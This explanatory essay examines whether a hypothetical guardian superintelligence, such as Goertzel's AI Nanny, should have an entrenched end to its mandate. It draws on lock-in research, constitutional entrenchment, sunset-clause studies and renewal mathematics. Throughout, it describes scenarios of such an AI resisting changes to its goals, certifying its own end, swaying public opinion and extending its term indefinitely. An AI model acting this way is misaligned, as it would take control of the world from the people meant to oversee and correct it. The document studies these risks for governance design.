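# Whether a guardian superintelligence's mandate should guarantee its own end

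## What a guardian superintelligence is and what ending its mandate would mean

A guardian superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system with power over the whole world and a limited job, chiefly to keep humanity from destroying itself. The idea has circulated among writers on the future of AI since about 2001. It usually starts from the worry that some technologies, including AI, will become so destructive and so easy to obtain that governments cannot control them. Anything that could control them would probably also be stronger than every government. This raises the question of whether the guardian's instructions should include a promise that its rule will end, and what form that promise would have to take.

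Writers define "superintelligence" in slightly different ways. Wilks (2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of "intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many general kinds of mental work. Wilks explains that the breadth matters because computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess. In *Superintelligent*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a scale on which a "weakly superhuman" machine beats all humans most of the time, a "strongly superhuman" one beats all of them by a significant margin, and an "optimal" one plays so well that nothing could do better. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman, or at least optimal, in every domain of thought. In tic-tac-toe, for example, it can only be optimal, because perfect play always leads to a draw. It will never lose, but it cannot beat a careful person.

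### The AI Nanny and other guardians

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) describes a guardian in unusually concrete terms in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. His AI Nanny is an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most kinds of mental work instead of just one. Goertzel imagines it as somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people are more intelligent than apes. He calls this "mildly superhuman", but people outdo apes by a wide margin at nearly any mental task, so the Nanny would probably count as a superintelligence on Yudkowsky's scale. It has access to online and physical surveillance systems around the world. It controls a huge force of robots and is connected to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic controls of homes and buildings. It has an explicit set of goals and chooses the actions it calculates will serve them best.

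The Nanny's makers would program those goals in at the start. The Nanny has strong inhibitions against changing its own goals and against rapidly changing its own intelligence. It must help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of things like food, water and housing. It must also stop people from developing technologies that would threaten its ability to do its job. It should avoid actions whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew them in advance, and it should stay open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals. It must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

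Goertzel wanted all this to gain time before the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far beyond ours transforms the world faster than anyone can follow. His argument has five premises. The first is that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. The second is that, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with fewer resources. The third is that people also become less able to monitor what others are building and to intervene before a disaster. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than a system that would reliably bring about a good Singularity. These four are factual claims, and Goertzel admits that none is certain. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable. Only this premise supports making the Nanny temporary, since the other four would equally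 support a permanent guardian. It also explains the name, because a nanny looks after children only until they grow up.

Some researchers doubt that a Nanny would be easier to build. *Nanny AI*, by TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg, reports that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that programming a safe one would mean solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", a superintelligence whose goals stay good for people however much it improves itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) saw some promise in the idea in their survey of safety proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, but could not tell whether precise goals for a Nanny would be any easier to write than goals for an AI with more freedom to act. An exit clause would be one of those goals, so the same doubt applies to it.

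Other guardians differ from the Nanny in how much they do and how long they stay, and the first does not determine the second. Yudkowsky gave a talk around 2001 in which he proposed a global "Sysop", according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who was in the audience. The Sysop was a superintelligence with absolute control that would enforce safety and prevent rogue AIs, much as a system operator runs a computer network. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, imagined a machine that guarantees security or a few other background conditions and that people would hardly notice in daily life. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises the physicist Max Tegmark's "Gatekeeper", which interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second superintelligence. In that scenario technological progress stays blocked forever. The abstract of Goertzel's later journal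 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), covers a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever as well as one that only delays it.

### The mandate and its entrenchment

A guardian's mandate is the text or set of goals that defines what it may do, for how long and for whom. The Nanny's mandate is its list of programmed goals. If governments set up a guardian by treaty, its mandate might start as a legal document that engineers then have to turn into goals, and those goals could differ from what the document says.

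A clause that ends the mandate does little if the guardian can delete it. Constitutional lawyers face the same problem with governments, and their remedy is entrenchment, which means making a rule hard or impossible to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* describes an imaginary queen, Regina, who holds every power of government except the power to make laws about religion. If she could lift that restriction whenever she liked, it is doubtful that it would bind her at all. It would look much more like a real limit if she could lift it only with the votes of two thirds of her subjects.

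Entrenchment comes in degrees. One procedure for amending the US Constitution requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress, followed by ratification by the states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Constitutionalism*). That is difficult, but Americans have done it many times. Suber (1999), in *Amendment*, describes the dangers of too much and too little entrenchment. A constitution that nobody can lawfully change cannot adapt, and the risk of revolution grows as it becomes less suited to circumstances. If change is too easy, a majority with a passing enthusiasm can abolish basic institutions. The article *Constitutional Handcuffs* rejects absolute entrenchment because it undermines the participation that gives constitutional government its meaning.

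For human constitutions, absolute entrenchment is partly a fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a constitution neither can nor should prevail over a sovereign people, who can set it aside. A guardian that protects its own goals and is stronger than everyone else could hold people to the document against their will. Goertzel's inhibition against goal changes would entrench the Nanny's whole mandate in this way, including the exit clause and any mistakes. He himself listed the objection that someone might notice a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when it was too late to undo, and his entire reply was "Oops."

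An exit guarantee is an entrenched clause under which the mandate must end once a stated event has occurred. That event is the trigger.

### Ending, amending, suspending and replacing

To end a mandate is to stop the guardian's authority for good. Yudkowsky gave a picture of this in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where he imagined a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background, and finally folds up and vanishes when it is no longer needed. (He added that he could not program this directly into an AI, since it was only the thought of his own human mind.)

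Amending the mandate changes its terms but leaves the guardian in power. Goertzel considered what to do if the Nanny's time ran out before anyone had solved the hard problems. One of his answers was to relaunch it with a more sophisticated condition for ceding control, which would rewrite the exit clause and keep the same kind of system in charge.

When people suspend a guardian, its powers stop for a while and then come back. Suppose it switched off its robots for a year so that inspectors could go through its records, then resumed work. People might feel free of it during that year, but the mandate would still be in force.

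Replacement changes who holds an office but keeps the office itself. Mexico, for example, limits each president to a single term, but the presidency continues. A newer AI that took over an old guardian's powers under the same mandate would be a replacement.

It is unclear whether Goertzel's exit clause would end the guardian's mandate. The Nanny must give up control to a more intelligent AI, but his sketch sets no terms for that successor. If the successor took over the same powers for the same purpose, humanity would only have exchanged one guardian for another, whereas the old mandate would have ended if people gave the successor a different task or took back much of the control themselves. When asked what would happen afterwards, Goertzel replied that he had no idea and that this was the whole point, because people would by then know far more about what was possible.

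### The four steps of an exit guarantee

Any exit guarantee needs four things to happen, in this order:

1. **A trigger occurs.** The event named in the mandate takes place in the world.
2. **A certifier declares it.** The certifier is the person, body or system with the authority to announce that the trigger has occurred.
3. **Someone or something carries out the ending.** This might be the guardian, which gives up its access and shuts down, or it might be people who are able to cut it off.
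4. **The guardian's functions stop or pass on.** A transfer of functions to people, institutions or another AI is a handover.

A guardian might, for example, have the sole job of preventing engineered pandemics, under a mandate that must end once every country can contain a new pathogen by itself. The trigger is the last country gaining that ability. An international panel of scientists acts as certifier, testing each country's defences and announcing the result. The guardian then gives up its control over laboratories. A public health agency takes over the monitoring of outbreaks, and the guardian's power to shut down a laboratory by force lapses. A failure at any of these points can defeat the guarantee. For instance, even if the panel does its work perfectly, the guardian might not comply, and nobody might be able to make it.

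The second step is easy to overlook because a trigger can seem to need no interpretation. Some usually need little, such as the end of a single presidential term. But Regina could claim that a law closing every shop on Sunday was about a common day of rest and had nothing to do with religion, and as her own judge she would win. Bishop Hoadly argued in a 1717 sermon before the English king that whoever has the final authority to interpret a law is the true lawgiver. If the guardian is its own certifier, it has that authority over its own end.

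Self-certification can still be meaningful. New Zealand's courts cannot strike down laws for exceeding constitutional limits, so legislators have to enforce those limits themselves, and parliaments on the British model have typically done so responsibly. But those parliaments also face political pressure from people who think they have overstepped, and a guardian stronger than everyone else might not.

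### Three triggers and two errors

The simplest trigger for ending the mandate is a date. Some laws have a sunset clause, which makes them lapse on a set date unless legislators renew them. A guardian's mandate could have one too.

The mandate could instead end once someone certifies that the danger has passed. A proposed ban on superintelligence would end on a similar condition. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that in October 2025 scientists and other public figures called for a prohibition that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable. Somebody would have to judge when that consensus existed.

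The remaining kind of trigger is a popular decision, most obviously a worldwide vote. A more exotic version would use a calculation of what people would decide, along the lines of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer.

Each of these triggers is a proxy for the condition that should end the mandate. A date, for example, reflects a guess about how long people will need protection. An exit guarantee can therefore fail in two ways. In a premature ending, the mandate ends before the trigger's real purpose has been met, for example because the scientific panel overlooked a country whose hospitals could not cope. In a missed ending, the mandate continues after it should have ended. For example, the panel might keep asking for one more test after the last country has built its defences, or the guardian might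 carry on after the panel has announced the result.

Both errors are judged by the purpose of the trigger, whatever its wording. A date clause can work as written and still end the mandate prematurely if the danger is at its height that day. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other. For example, a panel that demands stronger proof of safety will probably end the mandate too early less often but fail to end it on time more often.

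The dispute over exit guarantees is largely about whether it is more dangerous for the guardian to stay or to leave. If it stays, the result could be lock-in, a state of the world that can hardly be changed for a very long time once it has been reached. Bostrom warned that a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, "might be perpetually stable", and that if it went bad a whole civilization would go bad with it. If the guardian leaves, the dangers it had suppressed might return, and a publicly known trigger would give anyone who stood to gain from its absence a reason to bring about its departure.

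## The case for promising an end in advance

The main argument for an exit guarantee is that a guardian without one might never leave. Human regimes end sooner or later, whatever their founders intended. Hitler wanted his Reich to last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. If a guardian's rule were equally fragile, an exit clause would matter less, because people could wait for the guardian to fall. The usual reason for thinking that it would be less fragile comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

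### How an institution could last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that once artificial general intelligence exists, people could build an institution that pursues almost any chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argue that this is feasible, and mostly leave aside whether anyone would want to do it. Their argument assumes only roughly human-level AI, not superintelligence.

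The case begins with the problem of preserving values over time. People who write their values down lose most of the detail, which is why nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology. An AI's mind is data, so an institution could store the whole mind and question it later. Stored data does pick up random errors, but extra copies correct these very efficiently. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption and the system goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong result is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. This only works if the errors are independent. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would have to keep copies in many places.

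Stored values have no effect until someone acts on them. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who have ambitions of their own and sometimes change sides. An institution that used AI systems for all its essential work would not have this weakness if its designers could reliably give those systems the intended goals. Nobody knows how to do that yet, but the three authors suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem.

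An AI's values might still drift as it learned new things. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate. William MacAskill, who retells the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

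The remaining threat is enemies. An institution that already dominated the world could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power. A guardian would do much of this anyway, since that is roughly its job.

The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, thinks that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. An immortal ruler would therefore not be enough to remove the instability of past regimes, and the argument also depends on the loyal AI workforce and the absence of outside enemies.

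*AGI and Lock-in* calls the steps about memory and enemies solid, but expresses less confidence about giving AI systems the right goals and preventing drift. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named the lock-in argument as one of the weakest points of his own series on AI. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills that gap, but its argument is still about machines that nobody has built. It does not have to be right about trillions of years to matter for exit guarantees, because a few centuries under a bad mandate would be bad enough.

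### Why mistakes would last as well

The same machinery would preserve any mistakes in the first mandate. Suppose its drafters, worried about pandemics, forbid anyone to engineer viruses, forgetting that doctors use modified viruses to deliver gene therapy. The guardian enforces the ban. When patients complain, it consults a fresh copy of its original self, which confirms that the mandate forbids engineering viruses. Checking against the original can reveal departures from the first instructions but not errors in them.

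Finnveden and colleagues imagine a design that would handle this case better, in which stored minds understand both the institution's rules and its purpose. Such a mind would probably make an exception for gene therapy. This would help less if the people who wrote the mandate were mistaken about the purpose. If they believed that preventing catastrophe justified stopping all research in biology, a guardian that understood them perfectly would stop all of it.

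A short mandate would not be safe just because it was short. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and then those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The three periods add up to 70 years in office, and each makes the next easier to secure. A guardian with a 10-year mandate could do the same if its goals gave it no reason not to. The people writing the mandate should therefore settle how it ends before the guardian has any power, while they can still decide what the mandate contains.

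### MacAskill's proposal

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that all major new laws and institutions should be explicitly temporary. Each would have a reauthorisation clause and would lapse after some period, such as 20 years, unless people renewed it. Thomas Jefferson wanted laws to expire after 19 years. The period could also be measured by the amount of computation that computers had done, which might make more sense than counting years if AI caused a century's worth of change in a few years.

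MacAskill argues that AI could make a commitment last indefinitely, so people would have to choose to make it temporary. He thinks the case for doing so is strongest where we do not yet know enough to make the right decision, such as what rights AI systems should have or who should own the resources of space. He adds that it could also apply to the governance of a project to build artificial general intelligence. Such a project is close to a guardian, because he also thinks that whoever controls superintelligence might gradually become something like a world government. One aim of his proposal for such a project, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is to avoid locking in major decisions where possible.

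He says he has not vetted the ideas in the 2025 essay deeply, and he expects many of them to turn out to be misguided or even harmful. His proposal is also milder than an end that nobody can postpone. Under a reauthorisation clause, people can keep renewing an institution for as long as they like, so whether it ever ends depends on who does the renewing and how free they are to refuse.

His remaining reason is about consent. People may accept a power more readily if they know that it will end.

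### Does a promised end win people over?

If you oppose a law, a sunset clause limits how long you will have to put up with it. You will get another chance to argue against it, and in the meantime you can collect evidence that it was a bad idea. If the two sides then reach a stalemate, the law lapses. A country that feared a guardian might reason the same way. Supporters have the opposite worry, that a temporary law will do less of the good they hope for, so promising an end could lose some support as well as gain it.

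MacAskill's example of success is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 under interim agreements that were very favourable to the Americans. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. An American company, COMSAT, managed the satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar, the US got these terms quickly by agreeing to negotiate new ones later.

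The Americans had accepted a temporary arrangement, and they kept that commitment, giving up their dominance more or less as everyone had expected. Negotiations began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. The agreements capped the US share of the vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, with a transition period until 1979.

But the 1964 treaty promised the other countries only a renegotiation and did not guarantee an exit. Its text, published in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required a committee to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the governments were to aim for a replacement by 1 January 1970. They missed that target by three years, and the interim agreement stayed in force until the new one was ready.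 The committee had to consider making the interim arrangements permanent as one of its options. If the talks had collapsed, the United States would have kept its majority.

It is also hard to tell how much that promise influenced them. Any government could leave Intelsat on three months' notice, which must have made joining less frightening. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but according to MacAskill and Hadshar, they realised their technology was not good enough and settled for the best deal they could get, so they might well have joined without the promise. Nobody could leave a guardian's jurisdiction on three months' notice, so a promised end would have to provide much more of the reassurance.

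In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, the legal scholars Underhill and Ayres (2022) ran an experiment to isolate the effect of a sunset clause on support for a law. They recruited 1,639 American adults through Amazon MTurk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Each participant read about one proposed law and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. The law dealt with either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, and it was liberal, neutral or conservative. It had no sunset clause, a standard one (the law would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it) or a conditional one (it would expire in five years unless the health department certified that it had worked). About 91 people read each of the 18 versions.

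Across the whole sample, the sunset clauses made practically no difference. Neither kind changed average support by even a tenth of a point. The interesting results appeared when Underhill and Ayres divided people by their politics:

| Participants and law | No sunset | Standard sunset | Conditional sunset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, conservative law | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| Conservatives, liberal law | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
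| Liberals, liberal law | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives, conservative law | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals became noticeably more willing to accept a conservative law if it had an end date, but conservatives did not become more willing to accept a liberal one. Among everyone who read a law from the other side, sunset clauses had no overall effect on support. This is a problem for the consent argument, because a promised end is supposed to win over opponents.

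These numbers are limited evidence. The subgroups were too small for firm conclusions, Underhill and Ayres did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and five-year health laws are very different from a ruler of the world. Underhill and Ayres also discuss an earlier study that gives the argument more support. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel looked at 1,025 bills from the US Congress of 2007–2009 and found that 13% of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of the permanent ones. However, legislators choose which bills get a time limit, and those bills may differ from the permanent ones in other ways.

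In the same experiment, among people who read a law with a sunset clause, conservatives were more likely than liberals to think Congress would keep the law even if it did not work (3.60 against 2.93 on the seven-point scale). Perhaps a promised end only wins over people who believe the promise. The authors proposed this explanation after seeing the data, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, a guardian's exit clause would bring little consent unless people had good reason to think the guardian would obey it.

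### Why not leave it to later generations?

An obvious objection is that people do not need a guaranteed end if they can amend the mandate. They could dismiss the guardian whenever they wanted to, or keep it if they still needed it, and they would know far more when they decided than the people who wrote the guarantee. Finnveden and colleagues describe roughly this kind of institution, which would change only through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. If such an institution is possible, there seems to be little reason to also fix its end in advance.

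An exit clause changes what happens when nobody manages to act. An amendable mandate keeps the guardian in place by default, so those who want it gone have to win the argument. A mandate that lapses unless people renew it shifts that burden to the guardian's supporters. This matters most when there is deadlock. In a world of 200 countries where an amendment needs a two-thirds majority, 67 countries that like the guardian's rule can keep it in power against the wishes of the other 133. An exit clause would take away that veto.

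A guaranteed end would give a veto to the countries that want the guardian gone. If renewal, like amendment, needed a two-thirds vote, 67 countries could dismiss a guardian that 133 wanted to keep, possibly in the middle of an emergency. That would be an improvement only if failing to end the mandate when it should end is worse than ending it too early. If the problem is that the amendment threshold is too high, the drafters could lower it without adding an exit clause.

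Amendment can also fail through capture, when a small group gains control of a body that is supposed to act for everyone. The countries that did best under the guardian might come to dominate the council that could amend its mandate. The guardian could also try to influence public opinion. MacAskill thinks that a dictatorship with advanced AI would probably not need to terrorise its subjects, because it could design a population that endorsed it. A fixed end has the advantage of taking effect without a vote by a captured council.

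But a captured council can also vote to renew. In the US, Congress reversed a 2015 sunset of the Patriot Act within days. Underhill and Ayres also cite a survey of states that had required regular sunset reviews of their agencies. Twelve had abandoned the reviews, partly because of the expense and intensive lobbying, and partly because the reviews had not closed agencies as people had hoped. An end date can even attract lobbying, since legislators can demand concessions from groups anxious to keep a favourable law.

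The hardest case is dependence. If a guardian tracked every disease outbreak for 50 years, hardly anyone else might still know how to do it. People might regret this and still vote every year to keep the guardian, because it would always be a bad time to lose it. If they had known from the start that it would leave, they would have had a reason to keep training epidemiologists.

Even if the guardian's end is promised in advance, people might not prepare for it. They have little reason to if they expect a renewal, and those who have come to rely on a law tend to join the campaign to extend it. Sunset clauses can also discourage the long-term investments that a policy needs, as critics say of temporary tax credits for renewable energy. Only an end that nobody can postpone would reliably end people's dependence on the guardian, and the people alive at the time would be harmed by any gap it left.

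So a renewable end is mainly a remedy for deadlock. It does less about capture and dependence, which can corrupt a renewal just as they can corrupt an amendment. An end without renewal protects better against both, but it restricts later people, which is what the critics of lock-in objected to. A mandate could combine the two by making it easy to dismiss the guardian early and difficult to extend its stay. That would protect people fairly well against a guardian they no longer wanted, but it would lead to more premature endings.

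### Locking in the departure

A guardian such as Goertzel's AI Nanny would resist any change to its goals, whereas we have so far assumed that a guardian would accept people's amendments, as human governments more or less do. The same resistance would protect an exit clause included from the start.

The technology that could lock in a ruler could therefore also lock in the ruler's departure. Finnveden and colleagues' main claim allows for this, since they expect an institution to pursue its values until something outside stops it or until "the values in question imply that they should stop". The same methods of preservation would work for an exit clause. Extra copies would protect it from random errors, and a century later a fresh copy of the original AI could confirm that the guardian was meant to step down.

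This might help with consent too. People find it hard to bind themselves, and a government that promises to give up power in 20 years can change its mind before then. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that AI systems with goals chosen in advance could make such promises credible. MacAskill suggests that two countries could let AI systems enforce a treaty between them, and that the treaty need not last indefinitely. Each side would have to be able to verify that the systems had the agreed goals, which would take a much better understanding of how AI systems work internally than anyone has now. With that understanding, someone who would never trust a parliament to let its powers lapse might have grounds to trust a guardian to do so.

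The symmetry has limits. A clause with a badly chosen trigger would last as faithfully as a good one. The argument also depends on giving an AI the goals that its makers intend, a step that *AGI and Lock-in* treats as less certain. An exit clause may make that step harder. The dominant institution in the paper would last largely because it wants to keep its dominance, at least as a means to its other ends. A guardian with an exit clause would have to defend its power against everyone until the trigger occurred, and then give it up.

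## Ending on a date

A date is the simplest trigger because anyone can tell when it has arrived. No panel has to decide whether the world is safe, and nobody has to organise a vote. But people have to choose the date before the guardian starts work, when they know least about how long they will need it.

### Goertzel's 200 years

Goertzel's AI Nanny must cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He called the number "somewhat arbitrary" and said he included it for convenience of discussion. Nobody knows how long people would need to research a good Singularity.

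If they found the answer after only 20 years, they would have to wait another 180. Goertzel replied that patience is a virtue, since the Nanny would be keeping everyone alive and fairly happy in the meantime. His reply assumes that the Nanny works well and treats the 200 years as a fixed date, although the word "within" would allow the Nanny to hand over in year 20. If the date is fixed, nobody can persuade the Nanny to leave early by showing it a new AI that only looks safe. If it is a deadline, someone has to judge whether the new AI is good enough, and the date only matters if no AI has passed by then.

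If the research takes more than 200 years, Goertzel would relaunch the Nanny. But people could make the same case for a third and fourth launch, so his date does not guarantee that the world will ever be without a Nanny.

An end date limits the damage from a bad design. If someone finds a serious flaw just after the launch, the case to which Goertzel replied "Oops", a 200-year term means people have to live with it for about eight generations instead of forever. That would still outlast everyone alive at the launch, whereas most of them would outlive a 20-year term.

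But a short term is more likely to end before the research does. When it is very uncertain how long the research will take, no date makes both a premature ending and a long wait unlikely. Suppose the research is equally likely to take any length of time up to 400 years. A 200-year mandate then has a 50% chance of ending too early, and if the research does finish in time, people wait another 100 years on average for the guardian to leave. A 300-year mandate cuts the chance of a premature ending to 25% but raises the average wait to 150 years. A 20-year mandate reduces the average wait to 10 years but has a 95% chance of ending too early.

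### Jefferson's 19 years

A principle about consent can also justify an end date. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it yields during their lives. The dead have no rights over it, he reasoned, so they cannot bind later people to their debts or laws.

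To turn this into a number, Jefferson first imagined a generation whose members are all born on the same day, come of age at 21 and die together at 55. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for one year. Real generations overlap, so he replaced the shared day of death with the moment when most of the adults alive at the time of the decision have died.

Jefferson then needed to know how quickly adults die. The French naturalist Buffon had published a table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, and Jefferson imagined a country with 23,994 births a year where people die at the ages in the table. It would have 617,703 inhabitants, 348,417 of them over 21. Half of those adults would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it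 longer is "an act of force and not of right".

By this standard, Goertzel's 200 years is more than ten times too long. But the 19 years reflect eighteenth-century death rates. The average life in Jefferson's imaginary country lasts just under 26 years, because so many children die, and the same calculation would give a longer term today. If the AI Nanny succeeded in helping to abolish involuntary death, as it is required to try to do, the calculation might give no term, because the majority that accepted the guardian might never die off.

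Madison replied the following February in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, calling the idea a great one but doubting that it would work. He argued that the living inherit improvements as well as debts, and that a debt taken on to repel an invasion also benefits people not yet born. A constitution rewritten every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age, and each revision might create factions that would not otherwise exist. If the government also expired on the set date unless people actively renewed it, a mishap could leave the country with no government.

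Madison worried about what would happen as ordinary laws approached their end date. Most property rights depend on laws. If those laws were about to lapse, property would lose value, people would have less reason to work steadily, and those who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Shrewd people would also profit at everyone else's expense.

Jefferson argued that the power to repeal a law is no substitute for an end date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation obstruct repeal. Madison's best point was that the same obstacles would obstruct renewal, so a deadlocked country could lose a good law by accident. The world could likewise lose a guardian if deadlock blocked the renewal of its mandate.

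Madison preferred to assume that people who do not object to an established law have tacitly consented to it. This is reasonable where objecting is safe and sometimes works. Silence is much weaker evidence of consent under a guardian that nobody can remove.

### Years or computation

To see how MacAskill's idea of measuring a term in computation might work, suppose the mandate gives the guardian 20 units, where one unit is all the computation in the world during the guardian's first year. If computing stays at that level, the term lasts 20 years. If it doubles every year, the world performs 15 units in the first four years (1, 2, 4 and 8), and the term ends about a third of the way through the fifth.

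This would help if the danger and the research both move at the speed of computers. But training an epidemiologist takes as many years as ever, so a term that shrinks from 20 years to just over four could end before anyone is ready to take over the guardian's work.

The clock would also be easy to disturb. A guardian that controls AI might have good reasons to close data centres. If it halved the world's computing every year, the total would approach 2 units but never reach 20, so the mandate would never end. Someone who wanted the guardian gone could speed up the clock by running pointless calculations. Ending the mandate after 20 units or 30 years, whichever came first, would solve the problem of a stalled clock, but people could still speed it up. A big advantage of calendar time is that nobody can speed it up or slow it down.

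### Expiry, renewal and review

The mandate must also specify what happens on the date. Under absolute expiry, it ends and nobody can extend it. Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* recommends this kind of clause for emergency laws, such as those for a pandemic or a natural disaster. Even then, people could launch a new guardian the next day under an identical mandate, much as Goertzel proposed. Only a ban on future guardians would prevent that, and the ban would restrict later generations. Still, a relaunch would probably be harder than an extension, because the old guardian would already have given up its surveillance systems and robots.

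A gentler clause ends the mandate unless people renew it. The legal scholar Gersen (2007) argues in *Temporary Legislation* that this change of default matters a great deal because legislatures find it so hard to act.

An early example is in the US Constitution, which bars Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would force legislators to keep reconsidering whether the country needed an army. Each vote would also give the opposition a chance to warn the public. He thought that anyone plotting to build an army large enough to threaten liberty would have to keep cooperating through many votes. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right, because legislators might pass a temporary law more readily than a permanent one, and then pay less attention each time they renew it.

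The weakest clause requires a review on the date, and the mandate continues whatever the review finds. Frazier describes how differently such reviews can turn out. Between 2001 and 2006, nine US federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 of their regulations and changed very few. By 2014, a study of hundreds of reviews at 22 agencies found that the agencies had revised, clarified or removed some of the text in 90% of cases. So reviews can improve the details of a rule if officials take them seriously. It is less clear whether they would ever lead to a guardian's removal, because its opponents would still have to win a separate decision to end the mandate.

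### How long a renewable guardian would last

The length of a single term says little about how long a renewable guardian would stay. Let *T* be the length of a term and *r* the probability that people renew the mandate each time it comes up. The guardian is certain to serve its first term. It serves a second with probability *r*, a third with probability *r*², and so on. Its expected time in power is therefore

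*T* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …) = *T* / (1 − *r*).

For 20-year terms, this gives:

| Chance of renewal | Average time in power |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 years |
| 80% | 100 years |
| 90% | 200 years |
| 95% | 400 years |
| 99% | 2,000 years |

A 20-year mandate with a 90% chance of renewal each time lasts as long, on average, as Goertzel's 200-year one, but its length is much less predictable. The guardian has a 10% chance of leaving after 20 years and a 12% chance of staying for more than 400. It is slightly more likely than not to have left by year 140.

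Shorter terms would not necessarily help, because people might renew them more routinely. With two-year terms and a 99% chance of renewal each time, a mandate would also last 200 years on average. Congress has worked under the two-year limit on army funding for more than two centuries, and the United States still has a standing army.

The formula assumes that the chance of renewal never changes, but it will probably rise if people come to depend on the guardian. If the risk of dismissal is 10% at the first vote and halves at each vote after that, the guardian has an 81% chance of never leaving, even if people vote every 20 years forever. Letting the terms grow is also dangerous. If MacAskill's imaginary leaders, who double their term each time, have at least an even chance of succeeding at each step, their expected time in power is infinite.

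A mandate could counter this by making renewal harder each time, for instance by requiring 50% of the vote for a second term, 60% for a third and 70% for a fourth.

### Expiry dates in legislation

Legislators have long used expiry dates. By the mid-1770s, most of the American colonies had standing legislative committees to report on temporary laws that needed renewing. According to Gersen, Madison, despite his doubts about Jefferson's scheme, successfully argued in the first US Congress that a tax on imports should have an end date, because a revenue law of unlimited duration conflicted with republican principles.

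Some laws with end dates have expired on schedule. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse despite proposals to make it permanent. The Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, also had provisions that were due to expire. In late 2005 Congress extended them by three months, and in March 2006 it renewed most of them.

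Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, is sceptical of sunset clauses, mainly because of their effect on the American tax code. In the early 1990s fewer than two dozen tax provisions were about to expire. A decade or so later there were more than 100, and 69 were due to expire in 2010 alone. At the end of that year, legislators renewed important ones, including lower taxes on dividends and capital gains. Official estimates left out whatever a tax cut would cost after it expired, so legislators were using end dates to make cuts look cheaper and get around limits on their own spending.

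Kysar attributes this to the fact that Congress makes and enforces the rules for its own proceedings. It can sidestep them whenever it wants, so a sunset clause restrains only legislators who are willing to follow it. An end date might likewise fail to restrain a guardian that enforces its own mandate.

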